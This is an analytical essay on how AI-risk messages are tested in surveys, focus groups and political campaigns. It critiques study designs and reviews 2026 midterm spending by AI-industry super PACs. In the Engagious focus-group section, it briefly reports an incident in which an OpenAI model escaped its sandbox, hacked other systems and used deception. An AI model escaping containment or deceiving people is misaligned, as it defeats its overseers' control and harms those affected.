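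People who let AI answer surveys for them may view AI differently from other people, which could bias surveys about AI in particular. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the detection tests gave ratings more than twice as high, on average, as those who passed. A contaminated sample could understate public worry about AI. An AI respondent could also inflate treatment effects by inferring the researcher's hypothesis and giving answers that fit it. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reports that an AI respondent in work by the political scientist Sean Westwood could do this.

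A trustworthy write-up names the panel and reports how many people the researchers removed, for what reason, and from which group.

### Control groups and the wish to please

Without a control group, a warning usually looks more persuasive than it is. The comparison can also be skewed if the control group had fewer requirements to meet than the group that read the text, as in the experiments by the Georgia State team and by Battiston and colleagues. Giving the control group an unrelated text of the same length, with the same checks, largely removes that problem.

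Critics often suspect demand effects, in which participants adjust their answers to please the researcher, normally inflating the result. In online experiments, this seems to happen less often than critics assume. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five earlier designs with more than 12,000 participants and told randomly chosen people what the researchers expected to find, but this did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not reliably shift their answers that way. Jonathan de Quidt, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

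That evidence gives some reason to trust experiments that randomly assign messages and then ask everyone for an opinion. It gives less reason to trust surveys that ask people whether a message worked, or surveys whose participants know the researcher. For example, 20 of the 100 participants in Noah Wilson's pilot were friends and family, who had been hearing about AI risk from Wilson for months.

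### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson's main result is that 79% of participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Wilson concludes that public perceptions are "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence. But the pilot never measured anyone's concern. It asked, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", and offered five answers:

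| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Less concerned | 2% |
| No change | 19% |
| Slightly more concerned | 27% |
| Moderately more concerned | 31% |
| Much more concerned | 21% |

Three of the five options were for increased concern and only one was for decreased concern, so people who clicked at random would choose an increase 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, which means random clicking would produce an average of 1.0, compared with the participants' average of 1.5.

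A more serious problem, which a balanced set of answers would not fix, is that people asked how their opinion has changed often state their current opinion instead (Graham and Coppock, 2021, *Asking About Attitude Change*). In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. They probably meant that they supported Moore anyway.

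Graham and Coppock tested this with Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. One group read about the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support Cornish. In a separate randomized experiment, only some people read about the accusation, but everyone rated their support for him on a seven-point scale.

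| Party | What people said about their own change | Effect in the randomized experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% said "less likely" | +0.02 points (no detectable change) |
| Republicans | 57% said "no change" | −2.01 points |

The self-reports were wrong about which party the accusation had swayed. Democrats said they had turned against a candidate they would not have supported anyway, while Republicans underestimated how much the accusation had affected them. According to *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, self-reported change had the opposite sign from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons.

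Graham and Coppock suggest first asking people for their present opinion, then asking what it would have been without the information. In a SurveyMonkey survey on a new COVID variant, 39% said they had become more concerned when asked directly about change, against 17% with the two-step format. The two-step format still relies on people guessing what they would have thought, so a randomized comparison is better.

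Wilson's survey had no option for people who were already worried about AI, so their closest answer was "more concerned." AI Impacts instead asked people for a probability estimate before and after a short argument, and only 20% raised their estimate. The surveys asked about different things (concern and probability), but the question format probably explains much of the gap between their results.

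Wilson could have asked everyone "How concerned are you?" and compared readers with a control group that read nothing. The control group could not have answered the original question, which asked how the reading affected them. The 80 participants recruited through Prolific cost $125.71, or about $1.57 each. At that price, reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 780 people and cost roughly $1,200.

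Wilson also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, citing an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228. That statistic measures how much the four texts' effects differed from one another, not whether reading any of them raised concern. It would be zero if all four had frightened everyone equally. Wilson names the small sample as the pilot's main limitation, but a larger one would only have given a more precise estimate of the differences between texts.

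Phrases such as "did this make you more likely" are a warning sign. Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment used similar wording, but its comparison between positions is still informative because it used random assignment.

### What full disclosure reveals

The FrameWorks Institute's May 2026 methods supplement sets a much better example. It names the opt-in panel, lists the reasons for removing participants, and prints the questions and all 32 messages from its three randomized surveys. Outsiders can therefore judge how strong a conclusion the results support.

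The institute split the 7,867 participants into 35 groups, including three control groups that read nothing. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people. The institute converted answers to a 100-point scale. If the answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for one message's effect was about 3.7 points. The supplement's charts show 12 effects as percentage changes from the control group, ranging in size from 1.75% to 7.24%. If these percentages are treated as points on the 100-point scale, only five exceed the margin of error.

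The institute called effects significant if P was below 0.05, the conventional threshold, and "marginal" if P was between 0.05 and 0.10. It says it doesn't typically base recommendations on marginal effects, though it considers them when looking for broader patterns. The first survey had five sets of questions, on bias in AI, policies, confidence that society can fix the problem, the importance of the issue, and misconceptions. If the institute compared all 32 messages with a control group on five outcomes, it made 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight comparisons would be significant by chance and another eight would be marginal. The supplement describes no adjustment for the number of comparisons.

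Disclosure also reveals unresolved issues. Participants had to keep each message on screen for at least 30 seconds, while the control group went straight to the questions. According to the supplement, researchers refined the messages for the survey experiments after focus groups, but the surveys ran from July 2022 through March 2023 and the focus groups took place in August 2023. Either one of those dates or the described order must be wrong.

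The experiments also concern bias rather than catastrophe, and most participants answered before GPT-4 existed. The results therefore don't show how people would respond to an extinction warning in 2026.

### Results that stay unpublished

The supplement is open about its methods but gives results for only seven of the 32 messages. Their charts appear under a heading that describes them as data supporting the institute's recommendations, so the selection is clear. The supplement reports no results on policy support, although the surveys measured it. One of the missing messages argued that the system is rigged to put corporate profits over public interests, and its effect on policy support would help show whether blaming companies works.

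Selective publication usually makes messages look more persuasive than they are. Suppose a sponsor tests 20 messages that each raise support by one point, and the standard error of each estimate is three points. The best performer will appear to raise support by 6.6 points on average. A sponsor who publishes only that result will overstate the effect more than sixfold, even if the experiment was real and accurately reported. Retesting the winning message on new people would correct this, because the chance error that inflated its first result would not carry over.

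Academic journals prefer striking results, so null findings can go unpublished there too. Preregistration makes these omissions easier to find. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, for example, so a reader can check which ones they reported. When a study isn't preregistered, the best clue to missing results is a mismatch between the number of messages or questions in the methods and the number in the results.

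Fabrication is a much rarer danger, but it happens. Roth Smith (2026) reports in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* that a firm called Wedgewood Polls shut down in October 2026 after being exposed for inventing data that had entered prominent polling averages. Nothing suggests that anyone has fabricated a test of AI messages, but publishing anonymized responses would make fabrication harder.

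### The case for sponsored tests

Sponsors can reply that academic research is often too slow and artificial to guide a campaign. Seismic and its partners collected their ranking of 18 messages in two days. Battiston and colleagues surveyed people in autumn 2024 and published in 2026, after public opinion had moved. Sponsors can also test the actual video or speech they plan to use, rather than a text written to isolate one idea. Some sponsors, such as the AI Policy Institute, publish their full questions, so outsiders can tell which of the institute's questions included an objection.

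A campaign also has good reason to want accurate results, because picking a weak message wastes money. That incentive applies to the tests it uses internally, but not necessarily to those it releases to impress donors or politicians. Publication can also be slow. The FrameWorks Institute published its supplement three years after its last experiment.

No published study appears to have compared sponsored and academic tests of the same AI messages, so there is no direct estimate of how much sponsorship distorts results. The available figures suggest that a test's design strongly affects its results. Blue Rose Research, which doesn't share its method, reported effects of 0.6 to 1.9 points for its written messages to voters, smaller than many academic effects, though on a different outcome. Wilson's 79% came from a question that is unsuitable for measuring persuasion, whoever sponsors the survey.

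### From the survey to the field

Even a perfect survey experiment leaves out the people who would never see or finish the message, and the opponents who would reply to it. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people well before election day, but those effects faded.

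Opinions on AI may be easier to change than the choice between a Democrat and a Republican, because fewer people have a settled view. But no published field experiment appears to have tested whether the AI message that persuades people most in a survey also does so outside it.

Testing whether a campaign works outside a survey would be expensive. Suppose a video raises support for a safety law by five points among people who watch it in a survey. If 30% of the people a campaign targets watch it, and half the effect remains a few weeks later, average support among those targeted rises by 0.75 points. If 60% supported the law to begin with, detecting that rise would take about 67,000 people in each group.

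The ranking of messages might stay the same even if every effect shrank. It would change if some messages held attention better than others, because a survey that makes people read to the end doesn't measure that advantage.

### A checklist for readers

- Are the messages available in full, and do they differ only in their argument?
- How did the researchers recruit participants, and how many did they remove from each group?
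- Did a randomly chosen group see no message, or an unrelated one?
- Did everyone state their present opinion, or did readers report how much they had changed?
- Is there a margin of error for each effect, and for the differences between messages?
- How many messages, outcomes and subgroups did the researchers test, and how many results did they publish?
- Did the winning message win again with new people?
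- Did anyone measure opinions later, or behavior outside the survey?

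## How campaigns have used the results

Campaigners use message tests to choose their words, and polls to persuade politicians that voters support the campaign's position. But a campaign's message can rarely be traced to a particular test. In the 2026 American midterms, the two biggest political networks funded by the AI industry often ran ads that never mentioned AI, and neither appears to have published tests of those ads. No one appears to have used a comparison group to measure how a campaign about AI danger affected public opinion outside a survey.

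### The Engagious dial tests

The best-documented case of a test changing a script comes from the research firm Engagious. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29, 2026, and again on August 13 and 20. Engagious expected a script would need to start with people's current worries about AI, use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and only then ask for regulation.

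In the first round, the script supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants still supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

Between the rounds, full details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and used deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. In the second round, a simple account of it replaced the three executives. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

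It recommends this order:

1. Present problems, namely jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as a sign of emerging problems.
3. Future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report incidents and keep a "kill switch", and the government would tighten export controls on chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centers.

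The message "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in the first round because users didn't think it was happening to them. "AI is dehumanizing" did better in the second round, slightly more so among liberals. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

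A few conservative men objected that nothing would make China restrain itself if America did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so mutual limits might answer this objection.

### What the dial tests leave uncertain

These were small focus groups without random assignment, so they cannot measure the effect of the incident or of anything else in the script. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. If each round had included 20 conservatives, and 8 had found the catastrophic risks believable in July and 13 in August, that would be a rise of 25 percentage points with a margin of error of 30 points.

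Besides the incident, the second script also differed from the first by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*.

The first round leaves it unclear whether the recommended order increases support for the six policies at all. If participants supported them without worrying about catastrophe, making catastrophe more believable may not have added any support. It could still affect how strongly people feel, or whether they support more drastic policies. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a script with the executives' warnings, the incident, or neither, then asking about both the danger and the rules. Reliably detecting a five-point difference in support between any two scripts would take about 4,400 people.

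Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised great advances in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of the promises. This is only slightly reassuring for safety campaigners, because in other studies, arguments about China or the costs of regulation have looked stronger than praise for AI.

It is not publicly clear who commissioned the work. Engagious does not name its client, but it calls the policies regulations "we need", which suggests that the client favors them. No campaign appears to have said that it adopted the script.

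### Messages that only resemble a finding

A campaign can choose a message that tested well without having used the test results. For example, campaigners were pointing to real AI behavior long before the Engagious focus groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an April gathering in the Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One panelist, Jeffrey Ladish, had left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control.

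Progressive politicians have proposed taxing AI and sharing its profits, ideas similar to those in the populist videos that did well in Blue Rose Research's experiments. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar as a "messaging bill", meant to try out a progressive position on AI for 2026 and 2028 rather than to pass. Transformer compares it with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI sovereign wealth fund. Sanders and his allies were attacking billionaires long before anyone tested videos about AI, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they used the results.

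Better evidence of use comes from Safe to Say, an anonymous service that recommends wording to AI campaigners and lists the studies behind its recommendations. Its evidence on whether to ask for "standards" or a "ban" comes from the Potential Energy Coalition, which tests messages about climate change. The advice may be right, but people could react differently to a ban on a technology they have just started using.

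*Safe to Say* also shows how a study's design can become unclear when others cite it. It says the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, "A/B tested" statements for safety against statements for innovation, and that safety won by a factor of five to seven on every question. An A/B test is a randomized experiment, but a five-to-one win sounds more like the result of a forced choice between the two statements. The survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), covered 1,004 likely voters over two days in February and appears on the site of a campaign called the Human Statement.

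### What the midterm ads talked about

Two rival networks dominated AI-related political spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Both worked through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited money for political ads as long as they operate independently of candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic and passed about $24 million to three super PACs. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given money on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Because the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, outsiders can't tell whose money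 paid for the ads.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns, including those of the Leading the Future and Public First networks, and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience. NBC News found early ads from the two networks about immigration enforcement, Trump and health care.

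Advertising on issues other than AI makes sense if the goal is to elect a friendly candidate. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so an ad about immigration may win more votes than one about AI. Groups with other causes use the same tactic. But we can learn little from most of this spending about which AI arguments persuade people.

According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), Public First Action's first ad, in February, supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a bill to create a national AI framework. Leading with children's safety fits the American ranking of 18 messages, but nothing shows that the ranking influenced the ad. Children's safety was already one of Blackburn's main issues.

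On the other side, the industry-funded group Build American AI paid social media influencers to talk about the technology itself. WIRED (2026) quotes the line "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" and cites Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports and explained on Instagram how AI helps her stay organized. Together, these posts appealed to national competition and everyday usefulness. Viewers who didn't know that a political group had paid for such posts had less reason to be on guard, so a test that labeled the posts as political ads could underestimate their effect.

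Both networks can afford to test their ads, and professional campaigns often do so privately. Neither appears to have disclosed any tests, so outsiders don't know whether the networks left AI out of their ads because of test results or because consultants assumed other issues would work better.

### Polls as campaign material

Campaigns also use polls to tell politicians that a position is safe. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in competitive House districts. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that in competitive Senate races, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI legislation, concluded that voters were sending a clear message and that "we need AI legislation now". The figures support the claim that voters are worried,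 but don't show which legislation voters want or whether they would punish a politician who opposed it.

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette released another poll shortly before the election. Mousicos reported on October 30 that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Someone who reads that definition may well doubt that humans could stay in control, even if they had never considered the question.

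The firm collected the answers at the end of September, about a month before that report. The timing made the results more likely to reach people thinking about the election, but it isn't clear whether anyone commissioned the poll or used it in a campaign. An earlier survey of 2,000 adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), appears on the Future of Life Institute's site, but that doesn't establish that the institute paid for the 2026 poll.

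### Whether to start with present harms or extinction

Campaign groups disagree about how openly to talk about extinction, partly because their goals differ. Seismic wants a broad public movement for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that communication centered on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization. Seismic and its partners cite their ranking of messages as support for starting with jobs, children and other familiar concerns.

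Social Change Lab's British trial has given this side more evidence. On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. That overall share is encouraging for campaigners in general, but it doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign.

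The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president, states the extinction risk as directly as it can because it wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Harm to teenagers can justify age limits or safety tests, but hardly a worldwide halt, so MIRI has to convince people of a danger large enough to justify one. Soares also argues that audiences take the danger more seriously when speakers state it plainly, without seeming embarrassed.

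PauseAI organizes protests for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters argue that a pause is a simple demand and that public pressure helps people negotiating privately with governments. ControlAI takes the extinction argument directly to legislators, and more than 100 British parliamentarians have backed its campaign.

None of the three appears to have published a randomized test of its message. The closest is the before-and-after survey at Soares's Harvard talk, where estimates of the risk rose but there was no control group. ControlAI's list of supporters shows that many politicians will endorse a campaign that talks openly about extinction, but not that they would have been less willing to endorse one about jobs or cyberattacks. Politicians can also ask questions in a personal briefing, unlike people scrolling past an ad, so their response may not predict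 the public's.

Critics of extinction messages sometimes cite turnout rather than survey results. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than traveling to a protest, and the residents had a direct stake in the outcome. A fairer comparison would be to invite randomly chosen people to the same event, mention either extinction or a present harm in each invitation, and count how many people came in response to each version.

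### The Campaign for AI Safety's tests in 2023

Some groups that talk openly about extinction have tried to find better words for it. In 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted a moratorium on more capable AI, tested slogans and stories. It surveyed people about its billboards and invited supporters to submit narratives for testing. Nik reported in *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* that the campaign had only $2,073.24 in its account. Nik was spending the month testing messages for a handbook on how to explain existential risk and call for a moratorium.

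The Campaign for AI Safety found that the phrase "God-like AI" did not resonate well, especially with older people, and then tested alternatives. *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* reports that no phrase with a similar meaning did better on both agreement and concern. A more frightening phrase may raise concern among people who accept it but lead others to reject the whole sentence, so a campaign may have to decide whether agreement or concern matters more.

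The campaign also ran a trial radio ad on two stations in Cairns, Australia, but it doesn't appear to have published any measured effect. Radio was promising for a field test because people in one town could hear the ad while people elsewhere could not. The campaign could have compared the change in opinion in Cairns with the change in several similar towns. Randomly choosing which of many towns got the ad would have been better, since local news could affect opinion in any single town.

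### What election results say about the campaigns

The midterms did not produce an estimate of how campaign messages about AI affected votes. The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

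Both networks had claimed success before the vote. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* quotes Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, who said the attacks had backfired and Bores was leading. Leading the Future's own poll put Jack Schlossberg at 23%, Bores at 11%, and Lasher, the eventual winner, at 6%. Even an accurate poll could not have shown whether the attacks lost Bores votes or backfired by making a little-known state legislator famous, because nobody knows how he would have done without them.

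In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the night's results as a crushing blow to the industry's fight against regulation. But most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including those supported by the side that wants more regulation. A bad night for Republicans overall explains these losses more simply than voters' views on AI do.

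Win rates are also a poor measure of a super PAC's effectiveness. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that a super PAC can raise its win rate by spending a little in many races that its preferred candidates are almost certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups spent their money in a similar way. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

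Safe seats would have been a good place to run an experiment, because the networks risked little by withholding ads from some voters. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It could have randomly excluded a tenth of the households on its mailing and online advertising lists, then surveyed people in both groups about the candidates and AI regulation. Ads that never mentioned AI would probably have had almost no effect on views of regulation.
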